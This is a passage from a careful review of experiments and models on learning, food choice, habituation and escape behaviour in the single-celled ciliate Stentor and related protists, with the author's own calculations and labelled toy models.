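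The chance also doesn't look constant across the whole sample. Animals left after 25 of 69 first contractions (36 per cent), 9 of 33 second contractions (27 per cent) and 10 of 72 later ones (14 per cent). Two very persistent animals account for much of the fall, and without them the last figure is 23 per cent. But a fair coin would rarely produce animals that persistent. A cell tossing one would stay attached through 13 contractions about once in 8,000 attempts, and through 20 about once in a million. Jennings's typical animal, which contracted at least a dozen times before leaving, would occur about once in 4,000 attempts.

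The chance of leaving may fall over time because cells differ. If some leave readily and others rarely do, the ready ones go early, so the chance falls across the group even though it stays constant in each cell. Each cell may also become less likely to leave the longer it stays. The pooled data are consistent with either explanation.

Pooled data can also look memoryless when no individual cell is. If half of all cells always let go after exactly one contraction, a quarter after exactly two, an eighth after exactly three, and so on, the group would follow the fair-coin curve even though every cell was counting. Testing individuals would require letting each cell settle again after it detached and repeating the trial many times. A cell that counts would contract about the same number of times before letting go in each trial, while the number would vary for a cell that lets go at random. Dexter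 and colleagues followed three animals after they detached but left the later behaviour out of their analysis.

### What the order can show

Mild responses came before contraction in 40 of 44 animals (91 per cent). A memoryless cell, whose responses do not change over time, can produce a similar figure. Suppose each stimulus makes a cell bend with probability 0.9 and contract with probability 0.1, whatever happened before. Someone who watches until both responses have appeared will see bending first in 90 per cent of cases, because the first response is usually a bend (author's calculation).

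This cell would not fit the rest of the data, because it would bend nine times for every contraction, whereas the filmed animals contracted more than twice as often as they gave mild responses (counting bending and ciliary alteration together as one step). Most of the filmed animals also made only a few responses. If a memoryless cell responds just twice, a bend followed by a contraction (0.9 × 0.1) is as likely as a contraction followed by a bend (0.1 × 0.9), so the two orders would be equally common among cells that showed both responses. A strong order in short sequences is therefore better evidence that something changed, either in the cell or in the dose, than the 90 per cent example suggests.

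Better evidence would be a cell that responds differently to the same stimulus depending on what it did before. Marshall looked for this in cells that received two rounds of stimulation. Six of them began one round with ciliary reversal and the other with contraction, and five of those six began with reversal in the first round and contraction in the second. He took this as a sign of the shift to contraction that Jennings had described.

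The trend is weaker if one includes animals that received more than two pulses. Twenty animals contracted and then responded to a further pulse, either mildly or with another contraction. Eight of these had begun the experiment with a mild response but contracted at this later pulse. Four changed in the opposite direction, and eight did not change (author's count). If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur about two times in five, so this count provides very little support for the shift.

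### Predicting which cells leave

*Behavioural analysis of single-cell aneural ciliate, Stentor roeseli, using machine learning approaches* (Trinh, Wayland and Prabakaran, 2019) describes 188 recordings, made at Cambridge, of cells stimulated with beads. The modern evidence for the sequence therefore doesn't rest entirely on the original 70 animals, although Prabakaran had also worked on the earlier bead experiment with Dexter. Trinh and colleagues saw all of Jennings's responses, again with a lot of variation. The cilia often reversed before the cell had obviously bent, and contraction always preceded leaving. Some cells contracted immediately, perhaps because of the water pressure when the beads came out.

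Trinh and colleagues argue that the behaviour doesn't fit habituation, sensitisation (a growing response to repeated stimulation) or Staddon's mechanism of rising thresholds. They object that Staddon's mechanism would make every cell go through every step in order. This is a fair criticism of the version in which the lowest threshold always wins, but it is weaker against another model Staddon mentions, in which several leaky integrators compete, because that model can change the order.

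They then tried to predict whether a cell would leave. The inputs were the number of seconds it spent at rest, bending, reversing its cilia and contracting, plus its number of contractions. They tried three types of model:

- A decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, classified cells as staying if they had spent a long time contracting or reversing their cilia.
- A random forest, which combines the votes of many such trees, also ranked contraction time as the most useful input.
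- Small artificial neural networks, which combine the inputs through layers of simple calculating units, predicted leaving with an accuracy of about 59 per cent at best. The team trained three of these on 70 per cent of the observations and tested them on the rest.

With about 56 cells in the test set, random guessing would match or beat the networks' 59 per cent accuracy about one time in nine (author's calculation). Trinh and colleagues balanced the numbers of leavers and stayers in the training data, but their full set was very uneven, so always guessing the more common outcome might have beaten the networks.

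Trinh and colleagues take the networks' poor predictions as a sign of complex behaviour, and note that the networks had multiple artificial neurons, whereas Stentor is a single cell. But if leaving depends largely on chance, no network can predict it well, however simple the process is. The inputs also left out the order of the responses and the dose of beads, both of which might matter. The link between long contraction and staying may be an artefact, because a cell that leaves early has no time left to accumulate contractions. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that the decision process may be simple, and that more data might improve the predictions.

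### A walking cell as a state machine

There is better evidence for a state machine in another ciliate, *Euplotes*, which walks over surfaces on 14 leg-like bundles of cilia called cirri. For *A unicellular walker controlled by a microtubule-based finite-state machine* (2022), Larson, Garbus and colleagues filmed 13 cells walking in straight lines and recorded which cirri were moving at each of 2,343 moments. They grouped the patterns of movement into 32 states, which allows 1,024 kinds of transition, counting staying in the same state. Only 322 of these occurred, and only 173 more than once. Some of the missing ones may just be rare, since the team recorded only 1,423 transitions in all.

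The direction of the transitions is more informative. If the cirri moved without coordination, the cell should go from one state to another about as often as it goes back. Some transitions were equally common in both directions, but others went mostly one way, and the cell tended to cycle through three states in one direction. Larson and colleagues also found signs that the next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one, so the 32 visible states probably don't capture everything in the cell that affects its next step. The number 32 came from the team's grouping method, and they acknowledge that other groupings are possible.

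Bundles of microtubules, stiff protein filaments that form part of the cell's skeleton, connect the cirri. When Larson and colleagues treated cells with nocodazole, a drug that breaks microtubules down, both the walking and the transitions between states changed. The bundles therefore seem to help coordinate the gait, perhaps by passing mechanical forces between cirri. Exactly how they do so remains unclear, according to UCSF's *Single-Celled Organism Uses Internal ‘Computer’ to Walk* (2022).

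Nobody has comparable evidence for *Stentor*'s escape. The *Euplotes* team recorded an average of more than 100 transitions per cell during undisturbed walking, while most of the filmed *Stentor* responded only a few times, to a stimulus of unknown strength. Researchers have also not identified the molecules that would store *Stentor*'s state. *Euplotes* does show that a single cell can coordinate a long and varied series of movements by switching between internal states, and the proposed mechanism does not require the cell to have information about where it is going.

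## Feeding, food selection and hunger

Feeding is a second way to study what controls Stentor's behaviour. A cell that eats algae and refuses sand might be responding to how the particles feel, without registering whether they nourish it.

### From the current to the mouth

Schaeffer (1910), who worked under Jennings's direction at Johns Hopkins University, followed single particles through the blue-green species in *Selection of Food in Stentor Caeruleus*. He found that four groups of cilia act on a particle:

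1. The large cilia around the rim, called membranelles, drive water and particles against the disk. The water escapes over the rim.
2. Very small cilia on the disk carry the particles slowly towards the pouch and drop them over its edge.
3. Cilia in the pouch, and in the funnel that leads from it to the mouth, either pass a particle down to be swallowed or beat the other way and sweep it out.
4. Cilia on the sides of the body push used water and rejected particles away, so that the current doesn't bring them back.

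With large prey, the walls of the pouch and funnel also squeeze the animal towards the mouth.

The cilia that reject a particle can act very locally, whereas the ciliary reversal in the escape sequence clears the whole disk. Schaeffer saw cells throw a grain of sand out of the pouch while a food particle further down the funnel continued to the mouth.

### What the cells took and refused

Earlier biologists disagreed about whether microbes select their food. Doubters pointed out that ciliates swallow carmine, which has no food value, and Jennings concluded in 1902 that Stentor probably couldn't choose its food precisely. Schaeffer thought the doubters expected too much accuracy. He noted that horses sometimes chew old fence rails, and nobody infers from this that horses can't select their food.

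He let a cell anchor itself, held a very fine pipette above its disk and released particles, mostly one at a time. Feeding a cell 120 particles took about an hour and three-quarters. He counted a substance as food if cells could eat it for a long time without harm and if it shrank as it passed through the body. The single-celled algae *Phacus* and *Euglena* met this standard, but sulphur, glass and potato starch did not.

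| Particles offered | Food organisms taken | Indigestible particles taken |
|---|---|---|
| *Phacus*, sulphur | 12 of 15 | 1 of 14 |
| *Phacus*, starch | 50 of 52 | 1 of 19 |
| *Phacus*, starch, glass | 21 of 28 | 1 of 24 |
| *Phacus*, *Euglena*, sulphur, glass | 19 of 28 | 0 of 12 |

The food column includes three other organisms that turned up in the mixtures, all of which the cells refused. The cells took 83 per cent of the food and 4 per cent of the rest (author's calculation). The sample is tiny, because each row describes one cell, and the second and fourth rows describe the same cell on successive days. But in the second experiment Schaeffer switched between *Phacus* and starch at least seven times, and the cell's response switched too. Size doesn't explain the cell's choices, because the starch grains ranged from an eighth to four times the size of a *Phacus*.

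### Touch or taste

To find out what cue the cells used, Schaeffer killed algae and small paramecia (slipper-shaped ciliates) with heat, alcohol, iodine and other chemicals, washed them, and offered them along with live ones. The cells did not distinguish between dead and live organisms, and they took halves and quarters of cut-up organisms as readily as whole ones. But when he mashed the organisms into a jelly, the cells bent away or reversed their cilia. They refused starch even when he offered it in sugar solution or beef juice.

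Schaeffer concluded that Stentor selects food by touch, using some combination of weight, shape and surface texture. Liebsch (1976), in *Untersuchungen zur Nahrungsselektion von Stentor coeruleus (Ehrenberg)*, also found that physical properties matter, including a particle's density and sinking speed.

The jelly is weaker evidence for touch than the killed algae. Mashing the organisms releases their contents, which may have irritated Stentor chemically. Chemicals can stop Stentor from feeding, since cells contracted when Schaeffer left slightly too much quinine or iodine on their food. Washed, dead algae may also keep some of the surface chemistry of live ones.

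The cue, whether physical or chemical, normally accompanies nourishment. Carmine is useful in experiments because it provides the cue without the nourishment. To check a report that paramecia gradually learn to refuse carmine, Schaeffer kept Stentor and paramecia with carmine or India ink for 33 days, in vials that rolled inside a rotating jar to keep the particles mixed. The Stentors contained about as much carmine or ink at the end as at the start, so a month of getting nothing from these particles had not led the cells to refuse them. This is evidence against the idea that feeding success controls what the cell eats, but it is not decisive, because a cell may lose so little by swallowing a useless grain that it has no need to stop.

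### Preferences between kinds of prey

What a cell eats depends partly on how easy each kind of prey is to catch. Rapport, Berger and Reid (1972) accounted for this in *Determination of Food Preference of Stentor coeruleus* by comparing what cells ate from a mixture with what they ate when only one kind of prey was available.

Suppose that cells eat *n* of a certain prey on its own and *m* of it from a mixture of two. If they have no preference, they should eat half the usual number of each, so *m* = *n*/2. The preference coefficient is

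*p* = 2*m*/*n*

and the relative preference is the coefficient for one prey minus the coefficient for the other. To take an invented example, a cell eats 10 *Tetrahymena* (a small ciliate) or 100 *Chlamydomonas* (a very small green alga) when it has only one of them. From a mixture it eats 8 *Tetrahymena* and 20 *Chlamydomonas*. The coefficients are 1.6 and 0.4, so the cell prefers *Tetrahymena* even though it has eaten more *Chlamydomonas*.

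Rapport and colleagues gave groups of 25 cells either one or two kinds of prey for 20 minutes, then gently flattened each cell under a glass and counted the prey inside. Average intake ranged from 10.7 for *Tetrahymena* to 109.5 for *Chlamydomonas*. In mixtures, the cells preferred *Tetrahymena* and the colourless flagellate *Chilomonas* to the algae *Chlamydomonas* and *Euglena*. They showed no preference within either pair, and prey size didn't explain the pattern.

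The cells ate more in total from mixtures, which suggests that they were not full and may have taken some prey they would otherwise have refused. Their hunger may also have varied, because the first and last trials were about 14 hours apart. Both problems would be more likely to make a real preference harder to detect than to produce a false one.

Yet Schaeffer had found the opposite preference. When he gave his cells equal numbers of *Euglena* and a flagellate that was probably *Chilomonas*, they ate about six *Euglena* for every one of the other. The second flagellate doesn't seem to have been harder to catch, because cells given only one of these prey, at high density, ate similar numbers of either. The results may conflict because the strains differed, or because Schaeffer's flagellate irritated the cells, some of which contracted or swam foot first where it was dense. It is therefore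 clearer that *S. coeruleus* has preferences than which prey it prefers.

### What hunger changes

The cells became more selective as they filled up. Schaeffer offered one cell a mixture of *Trachelomonas*, a round alga, and a *Euglena* that contracts into a ball of almost the same size. Among the first ten organisms, the cell took six of the seven *Euglena* and two of the three *Trachelomonas*. Among the last twelve, it took two of the five *Euglena* and none of the seven *Trachelomonas*.

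In another experiment, a hungry cell took 73 of 118 *Phacus*. The next day, with half-digested *Phacus* still visible inside it, the same cell took only 10 of 75 particles from a mixture of *Phacus* and *Euglena*. Eleven of the 75 were repeat offers of a single *Euglena*, but excluding them raises the share taken only from 13 to about 16 per cent (author's calculation). Fatigue is unlikely to explain the drop, because other cells swallowed as many as 11,000 small *Euglena* in two or three hours.

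Hunger also affects the earlier stages of feeding. Liebsch found that cells normally sort particles once before the entrance to the mouth cavity and again inside it, and that hungry cells skip the first sorting. *Quantitative Untersuchungen zur Nahrungsaufnahme von Stentor coeruleus Ehrenberg* (Wenzel and Liebsch, 1975) reports five-hour experiments in which the rate of feeding depended on both how much prey was in the water and how long the cells had been eating. Schaeffer noticed that hungry cells stretch out fully and spread their disks, while full ones often hang down or lie on debris with their membranelles beating weakly. He thought the posture might be partly mechanical, because strong beating pulls the disk away from the foot.

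Hunger adds a condition to the feeding rule, so that "if food touches the mouth, swallow" becomes "if food touches the mouth and the cell is unfed, swallow". The added condition concerns the inside of the cell, but the rule still leads directly from conditions to a response. Hunger is part of the internal state *q* in *r* = *f*(*s*, *q*).

Schaeffer's results require a graded version of this rule. Suppose that the cell swallows a particle if the strength of its stimulus, *a*, is above a threshold *θ*, which eating raises and digestion lowers. Let *a* be 3 for *Euglena*, 2 for *Phacus* and 1 for *Trachelomonas* (the numbers are invented). A hungry cell with *θ* at 0.5 takes all three. At 1.5 it refuses *Trachelomonas*, and at 2.5 it takes only *Euglena*. The cell becomes fussier because *θ* has risen, without estimating how much good another *Euglena* would do. A second level of control would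 need that estimate.

Sometimes a particle moves up and down the funnel several times before the cell swallows or rejects it, which looks like hesitation. Schaeffer called these reversals loops. He proposed that swallowing and rejection have separate thresholds, and that when a particle stimulates both mechanisms to a similar degree, the cilia don't beat in a coordinated way and the particle goes back and forth. On his account, each pass adds to the stimulus until the cell either swallows or rejects the particle. About 80 per cent of the particles that looped ended up outside the cell. Loops were most common in cells that had just begun to fill up, when the two thresholds would be closest together. Schaeffer devised the explanation after seeing this pattern, so the pattern doesn't test it, but such a build-up would produce apparent hesitation without the cell comparing outcomes.

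"Unfed" only approximately describes the internal state. Cells that spent 20 minutes in water with carmine took in a volume of it equal to 400 *Euglena*. When live *Euglena* were also present, the cells ate about 275 of them and a volume of carmine equal to only four. Schaeffer then tried large paramecia, which kept brushing against the cells but always escaped. The cells took in only half as much carmine as they did without the paramecia. Paramecia also eat carmine, so they might have used some of it up, but several hundred had about the same effect as several thousand, which makes that explanation less likely. Contact with food seems to make a cell more selective even if it doesn't get to eat, so in this case the cell responds to a local cue that usually accompanies successful feeding.

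Contact may have had the opposite effect on a cell that had gorged on paramecia for two days. At first the cell contracted or slowed its cilia whenever the pipette came near, but after five *Trachelomonas* had touched it, it began to accept one occasionally. This was only one cell, and it also had time to get used to the pipette. If both effects are real, the cell's state involves more than one quantity.

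### Food against danger

In all of these experiments, the cell could have been following one set of rules for food and a separate set for irritation. A cell that weighed food against danger would tolerate more irritation when it had more to gain by staying.

Schaeffer made an observation that comes close to testing this. He could poke around the pouch of a hungry cell a good deal before it contracted, while a full cell usually contracted at the faintest touch there. Hunger didn't seem to affect the response to a touch on the side of the body. A local change in sensitivity explains this more simply than a greater willingness to take risks for food, and it would also help a hungry cell swallow struggling prey. Contraction interrupts a meal wherever the touch lands, so a hungry cell that was balancing danger against lost food should have become more tolerant of touches on its side too, unless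 it treats a touch near the mouth as possible prey.

Carmine could be a better test, because Stentor swallows it when it is sparse and avoids it when it is dense. Schaeffer saw Stentor avoid it in several ways that Jennings had not described. Some cells rolled the grains around the disk and dropped them off the side away from the pouch. One group stayed contracted for more than two and three-quarter hours, and other cells swam foot first for over three hours. Schaeffer doesn't report comparing hungry and full cells in the same dense cloud of carmine.

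A direct test would be to give fed and starved *S. roeseli* identical pulses of an irritant, with prey in the current for half of each group. If hunger simply makes cells less sensitive, starved cells should tolerate the irritant longer whether or not prey is present. If cells weigh food against irritation, starved cells should tolerate it especially long when prey is present.

Even the second result would fit a single rule, such as "if irritated and unfed, with food touching the pouch, delay contraction". The evidence that the cell weighs food against danger would be stronger if doubling the supply of prey offset the same increase in irritation for several prey species and several irritants. The cell would then seem to combine food and danger into one quantity. But it could still calculate this quantity from what was touching it at that moment, without predicting what would happen if it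 stayed.

### Where a cell settles

An anchored cell feeds in one place for a while, so its choice of site might depend on how well it can feed there. Echigoya, Sato and colleagues (2022) filmed individual *S. coeruleus* for about 40 minutes in round chambers 5 millimetres across and 0.3 millimetres deep (*Switching of behavioral modes and their modulation by a geometrical cue*). Some chambers were empty, and others contained a disk-shaped obstacle that left two narrow dead ends between it and the wall. The cells are cone-shaped while they swim, but stretch into a trumpet shape when they swim slowly or anchor.

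The cells were trumpet-shaped for 22 per cent of the time in empty chambers and 72 per cent of the time in chambers with the obstacle. Ten of the 12 cells in chambers with the obstacle anchored in a dead end at some point, and nine of these faced the open water while feeding. Cells anchored 28.0 times per square millimetre in the dead ends and 0.9 times per square millimetre elsewhere.

This 31-fold difference exaggerates how strongly a dead end makes a cell anchor, because unattached cells also spent about 14 times as long per square millimetre in the dead ends as elsewhere. Per minute spent unattached, a cell was only about twice as likely to anchor in a dead end as elsewhere (author's calculation). Much of the 31-fold difference may arise because swimming cells take a while to get out of a dead end.

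The cells probably did not settle there because they were eating well. Echigoya and colleagues had washed them and starved them for several hours, and describe no prey in the chambers. If the cells had been judging sites by how well they fed, they might also have stayed longer at the better ones. They stayed attached for an average of 603 seconds in the dead ends and 411 seconds elsewhere, but the times varied so much that a difference this large could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.50). This is a weak test, because there was no prey to make one site better than another.

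The team suggest two local cues. The walls change the flow of water around the cilia, and they slow the escape of chemicals that the cell secretes, so the concentration rises. The experiment didn't test either cue. A cell following a rule such as "if secretions build up, slow down and attach" would end up in narrow spaces without any information about their shape or the food in them.

Even the direction the cells faced may not require a choice, because the sticky end is the foot and, according to Echigoya and colleagues, a swimmer of this type tends to pull away from walls. The researchers argue that narrow sites offer shelter from predators and better feeding. The feeding benefit is uncertain, because eddies near a surface can bring back water the cell has already filtered, although they can also give it another chance at prey it missed.

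### Feeding in groups

Stentor cells may also feed better in groups. In *Cooperative hydrodynamics accompany multicellular-like colonial organization in the unicellular ciliate Stentor*, Shekhar, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that cells feeding together produce faster currents than single cells do, which gives them access to a wider range of prey. Every member benefits, but cells whose own currents are slower gain more.

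The faster current is a physical effect of cells beating their cilia close together, and it would occur even if they had gathered by accident. The benefit could explain why evolution favoured cells that settle near others, whatever cue brings them together. Stentors might respond to the faster flow, to chemicals from their neighbours or to the same surface features that attract single cells.

An experimenter could separate these cues from feeding success by changing the supply of prey without changing the current. If cells respond to how much they catch, they should leave a group more readily when its fast current carries no food, and stay near a neighbour with a weak current when extra prey is added. If they respond to flow, they should stay in the fast current even without food and leave the weak one despite the extra prey. If the feeding gain keeps cells together, slow feeders should also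 be less likely to leave, because they gain more from company. This last result would be weaker evidence on its own, because slow feeders also experience the greatest change in flow.

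## Habituation and associative learning in Stentor

In the escape experiments, cells tended to respond more drastically as the irritation continued. Repeated taps on the dish have the opposite effect on *S. coeruleus*, which contracts at first and then gradually stops responding. Biologists call this decline habituation if neither fatigue nor sensory damage causes it. An experimenter can repeat a tap much more exactly than a puff of carmine or beads, so habituation makes it easier to study how a cell's past changes its behaviour.

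### Ruling out fatigue and damage

Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023), in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, stuck a dish of cells to a steel ruler clamped at one end. An electromagnet pulled the free end down 4.0 millimetres for a weak tap and 5.3 for a moderate one. Before tapping, the team gave the cells eight hours to recover from being moved, and they kept the room lights on because Stentor reacts to changes in light. They usually tapped once a minute, since a contracted cell needs about that long to stretch out again, and recorded which cells contracted each time.

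Habituated cells still contract when the tap is harder, and Rajan, Chudinov and Marshall (2023), in *Studying Habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, add that they also contract in response to light. The cells therefore still have the energy to contract, so fatigue doesn't explain why they stop responding to the original taps. Cells also stop responding to weak taps sooner than to strong ones, and they hardly habituate to very strong taps. Fatigue would have the opposite effect, because strong taps cause the most contractions. David Wood, the Stentor researcher who doubted Jennings's account of escape, found that the number and pattern of taps determined how far a cell habituated, not the number of contractions.

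Damage is harder to rule out with a stronger tap, because a damaged sensor might still respond to one. Recovery is better evidence against damage. Rajan and colleagues tapped cells once a minute for half an hour, then left them alone for 15 minutes. When tapping resumed, 90 per cent of the habituated cells were fully responsive again, which would be a surprisingly quick recovery from an injury.

### Wood's recordings

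A tap opens channels in the cell's membrane and causes a small change in voltage called the receptor potential. If this change is large enough, it triggers an action potential. Calcium then flows in and makes fibres along the body shorten. Habituation could come from a change at any of these steps.

In 1988, Wood located the change by recording the cell's voltages during habituation. According to Rajan and colleagues, the receptor potential shrank while the action potential stayed almost the same. The cell kept its channels, but they responded differently to voltage, so the same tap let less current through. Wood suggested that the cell chemically modifies the part of the channel that senses voltage, possibly by attaching a phosphate group.

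When an experimenter stimulates one region of the cell's surface, the whole cell habituates, so the effect must reach channels that did not receive the stimulus directly. This counts against the objection that habituation is just a sensor growing less sensitive with use. Whether to call a reversible change in a sensor "learning" is partly a matter of definition. It counts as learning under the definition used here because the cell responds less to a repeated stimulus without being tired or damaged.

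### A gradual decline or a switch

If the channels change one by one, a cell's response should fade gradually. Wood saw a gradual decline in groups of cells, but averaging can produce one even if no single cell changes gradually. Suppose each cell contracts at 80 per cent of taps until it switches abruptly to contracting at 10 per cent, with a 15 per cent chance of switching between one tap and the next. The share of cells that contract would fall smoothly from 80 per cent at the first tap to 41 per cent at the sixth and 24 per cent at the eleventh (author's calculation).

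Rajan and colleagues followed 22 individual cells through a series of moderate taps. For each cell, they looked for the point that best divided its record into a more responsive and a less responsive part. In 20 cells the two parts differed significantly, and the team found no further step within either part. When they shuffled each cell's responses, the steps looked much weaker.

This test can also detect a step where there is none. When the team simulated cells whose chance of contracting fell gradually along the group's curve, some of these also appeared to switch. The real cells fitted a single step better, but the comparison could not strictly exclude a gradual decline.

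The timing of the steps is stronger evidence. If switching is memoryless, like detachment in Dexter and colleagues' model, most cells will switch early and a few much later. The 18 cells analysed followed that pattern closely, while the simulated cells did not. With weak taps, a switch again fitted the data better, but a gradual decline was also compatible with them. However, all the simulated cells declined at the same pace. Real cells vary, and a mixture of cells declining at different speeds might resemble a switch more closely.

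Strong taps produced a different pattern. All 20 cells examined switched, but most did so between the fifth and tenth taps instead of near the start. This would be expected if about five hidden random events had to happen in the cell before its behaviour changed. The chance of switching would then depend on how many of these events had already happened, so at high force the cell does retain some trace of its progress towards switching.

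*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026), a much larger study from Harvard, fits each cell's responses with a curve that can be sharp or gradual. Responses declined sharply with taps every minute, but more gradually with taps every two or three minutes. An abrupt switch may therefore be typical of one tapping rate rather than of habituation in general.

### The two-state model

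Rajan and colleagues summarise their results with a model in which a cell is either responsive or unresponsive. It contracts with probability *P*₁ in the responsive state and *P*₂ in the unresponsive one. Between taps, a responsive cell becomes unresponsive with probability *p*₁₂, and an unresponsive cell switches back with probability *p*₂₁. If the tapping continues, the share of cells that contract levels off at

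(*P*₂*p*₁₂ + *P*₁*p*₂₁) / (*p*₁₂ + *p*₂₁)

In the invented example above, *p*₂₁ is zero, so the share would eventually reach *P*₂, or 10 per cent. When the team fitted the model to real cells, *p*₁₂ was roughly twice as high for weaker taps, which explains why cells habituate to them faster.

The return to responsiveness was more puzzling because it sped up once the tapping stopped. During tapping, habituated cells became responsive again at a rate (*p*₂₁) of only about 0.001 per minute, so recovery should have taken hours. After the tapping stopped, the rate was about 0.15 per minute, and most cells recovered within 15 minutes. Rajan and colleagues compare this to a watchdog timer, a device that acts only when signals have stopped arriving for long enough.

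### Protein synthesis and CaMKII

In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), Rajan, Albright and colleagues looked for the molecules involved in habituation. They treated cells with cycloheximide and puromycin, two drugs that impair protein production. The cells habituated faster, the opposite of what such drugs do to learning in animals. If habituation depended on making new proteins, the drugs should have slowed it. The result therefore favours Wood's proposal that habituation depends on a change to proteins the cell already has.

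In *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, Gadye connects the findings with calcium signalling and CaMKII, a calcium-activated enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. This would fit Wood's proposal well, because calcium enters the cell whenever it contracts. But calcium from contraction can't be the whole trigger if habituation depends on the number of taps rather than the number of contractions.

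Nerve cells use CaMKII in learning, so UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes Stentor's machinery as similar to that of neurons. The similarity is interesting for the evolution of learning, but we can infer little from it about how much a Stentor can learn, because CaMKII also helps heart muscle cells control their beat.

It is less clear why the drugs would speed up habituation. The cell may normally make a short-lived protein that undoes the change, or it may keep adding unmodified channels to its membrane. A drug that weakened the cells could also appear to speed up habituation, so the comparison is fair only if treated and untreated cells start out equally responsive. The result also does not show that Stentor can do without new proteins for memories that last for hours.

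### A simple biochemical model

The following sketch (the author's) turns Wood's idea into a model with two variables. The first, *c*, is the activity of an enzyme such as CaMKII, which is 1 for ten seconds after each tap and 0 the rest of the time. The second, *m*, is the fraction of channels that carry a phosphate group. With time in minutes,

d*m*/d*t* = 0.6*c*(1 − *m*) − 0.15*m*

The first term describes the enzyme modifying channels, and the second describes another enzyme restoring them. Rajan and colleagues measured the recovery rate of 0.15, but the other numbers are invented. A tap of strength *s* makes the cell contract if *s*(1 − *m*) is greater than 1. The cell therefore ignores a weak tap of strength 4/3 once *m* passes 0.25, and a strong tap of strength 2 once *m* passes 0.5.

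| Stimulation | What the model cell does | What real cells do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak taps once a minute | Contracts five times, then stops | Habituate fairly quickly |
| Strong taps once a minute | Never stops contracting | Habituate slowly, if at all |
| Weak taps every 1.2 seconds | Stops after about 25 taps, in 30 seconds | Need more taps but much less time (tested with strong taps) |
| Rest after a long series of weak taps | Responds again in under four minutes | 90 per cent recover within 15 minutes |

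The model includes *c* to explain the third row. If each tap modified a fixed share of the channels, rapid tapping would need no more taps than slow tapping. In the model, taps that arrive while the enzyme is already active only keep it active, so many of them add little.

The model can also explain the slow recovery during tapping without a separate timer. Each tap replaces the phosphate groups that the restoring enzyme removed during the previous minute, so *m* doesn't fall below about 0.38 while tapping continues. When the tapping stops, the enzyme keeps removing them at the same rate, and the cell soon becomes responsive.

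Contraction stops suddenly in this model even though *m* rises smoothly, because the rule for contracting has a threshold. A sudden change in behaviour therefore doesn't require a sudden change in the chemistry. However, identical model cells would all stop at the same tap, whereas real cells given moderate taps switch at widely varying times. Rajan and colleagues suggest that the channels change in a coordinated way, which could make the switch both sudden and random.

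The model also fails to reproduce longer memory. After an hour's rest, *m* is almost zero and the model cell habituates as it did the first time, whereas real cells habituate faster in a second series of taps. Incomplete recovery could explain this, since a partly recovered cell starts closer to its habituated level. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* compares how fast the response was falling in each series at the point where cells were equally likely to contract. The speeds should have matched if the cells had merely failed to recover fully, but they differed.

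One of the study's reviewers, who had suspected incomplete recovery, found this result very strong. But the researchers agreed to be more cautious about how this longer memory fades, and one combination of intervals gave an odd curve. The model could include such a memory by letting the 0.6 rise during tapping and drift back over several hours. Marshall's *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism* also describes a model that uses separate time scales to explain a wide range of findings about Stentor's habituation.

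### What habituation changes

Habituation weakens the rule "if tapped, contract". A tap can still trigger the same contraction, but is less likely to because an internal state, such as *m*, has changed. Contracting interrupts feeding, so ignoring harmless taps probably benefits the cell, and this may be why habituation evolved. But nothing in the model represents whether the taps are harmless. If a weak tap regularly came just before an injury, the model cell would learn to ignore it just as quickly.

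Habituation also can't explain the escape sequence by itself. Rajan and colleagues point out that their two-state model would not produce several different responses in sequence, as seen in *S. roeseli*. They do see a single step in the few individual records of contraction that Jennings published for that species. Harvard Medical School's *How Cells Habituate* says that *S. roeseli* may be capable of habituation too. The article covers theoretical work co-led by Jeremy Gunawardena, one of the researchers behind the bead experiment. A theoretical model can make this plausible, but testing it would still require tapping the cells and observing their responses.

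### The older dispute over *Paramecium*

A cell that could learn that a weak tap comes before something worse would be capable of associative learning. Since the 1950s, when the psychologist Beatrice Gelber began training *Paramecium*, biologists have argued about whether any single cell can do this. According to The Scientist's *Infographic*, her cells ignored a bare wire but swam to one coated with bacteria, which they eat. After several sessions with the coated wire, they also swam to a bare one. Cells exposed to only a bare wire during training, or to no wire, did not.

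The psychologist Donald Jensen objected in 1957 that the coated wire would leave bacteria in the water. *Paramecium* gathers where there are bacteria, so the trained cells might have stayed near the wire because of leftover food. These two controls don't rule this out, because neither group had received any bacteria. A better control would add bacteria without the wire and then test the cells with a bare wire.

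In *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979) used no food. They exposed single cells to a vibration from a loudspeaker, followed by an electric shock that made them jerk backwards. At first the cells did not jerk in response to the vibration, but they increasingly did so before the shock arrived. Other cells received vibrations and shocks at the same intervals but never together, and they showed no lasting increase in jerking. This design is a much better test of whether the pairing matters.

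Many biologists remained unconvinced. Samuel Gershman, the Harvard neuroscientist whose 2021 review reopened the question, told The Scientist in *Can Single Cells Learn* that the idea "still doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* researchers.

### Pairing weak and strong taps

In 2026, Gershman's group reported in a preprint that *S. coeruleus* can learn by association. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes the experiment. The team let a few dozen cells settle for several hours, then gave them a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds and recorded how many cells contracted between the two taps. A weak tap normally makes only a modest share of cells contract, but this share rose with repeated pairing and later fell again. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when Refractor reported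 on it.

Gershman thinks the cells learned to treat the weak tap as a warning, and that habituation later weakened the response. His main evidence, as he explains in Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*, a Russian news report, is that cells that received only weak taps did not show the same rise and fall. Rambler also says that Stentor would be the first protist (roughly, a single-celled organism with a nucleus) known to learn by association. That would be true only if we discount the *Paramecium* experiment with vibration and shock, even though its controls addressed the obvious alternative.

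The cells were probably not just contracting to a rhythm. Rajan and colleagues had tested for this by giving cells a strong tap every minute and then skipping one. No cell contracted when the skipped tap was due.

### How sensitisation could produce the same result

A more serious alternative is sensitisation, in which a strong stimulus leaves the cell more responsive to everything for a while. Someone who has just heard a loud bang may jump at a creaking floorboard without having learned that creaks come before bangs. In the Stentor experiment, each weak tap came 44 seconds after the previous strong one. If the strong taps caused sensitisation that lasted that long, more cells would contract at the weak tap even if they had learned nothing about the order of the taps.

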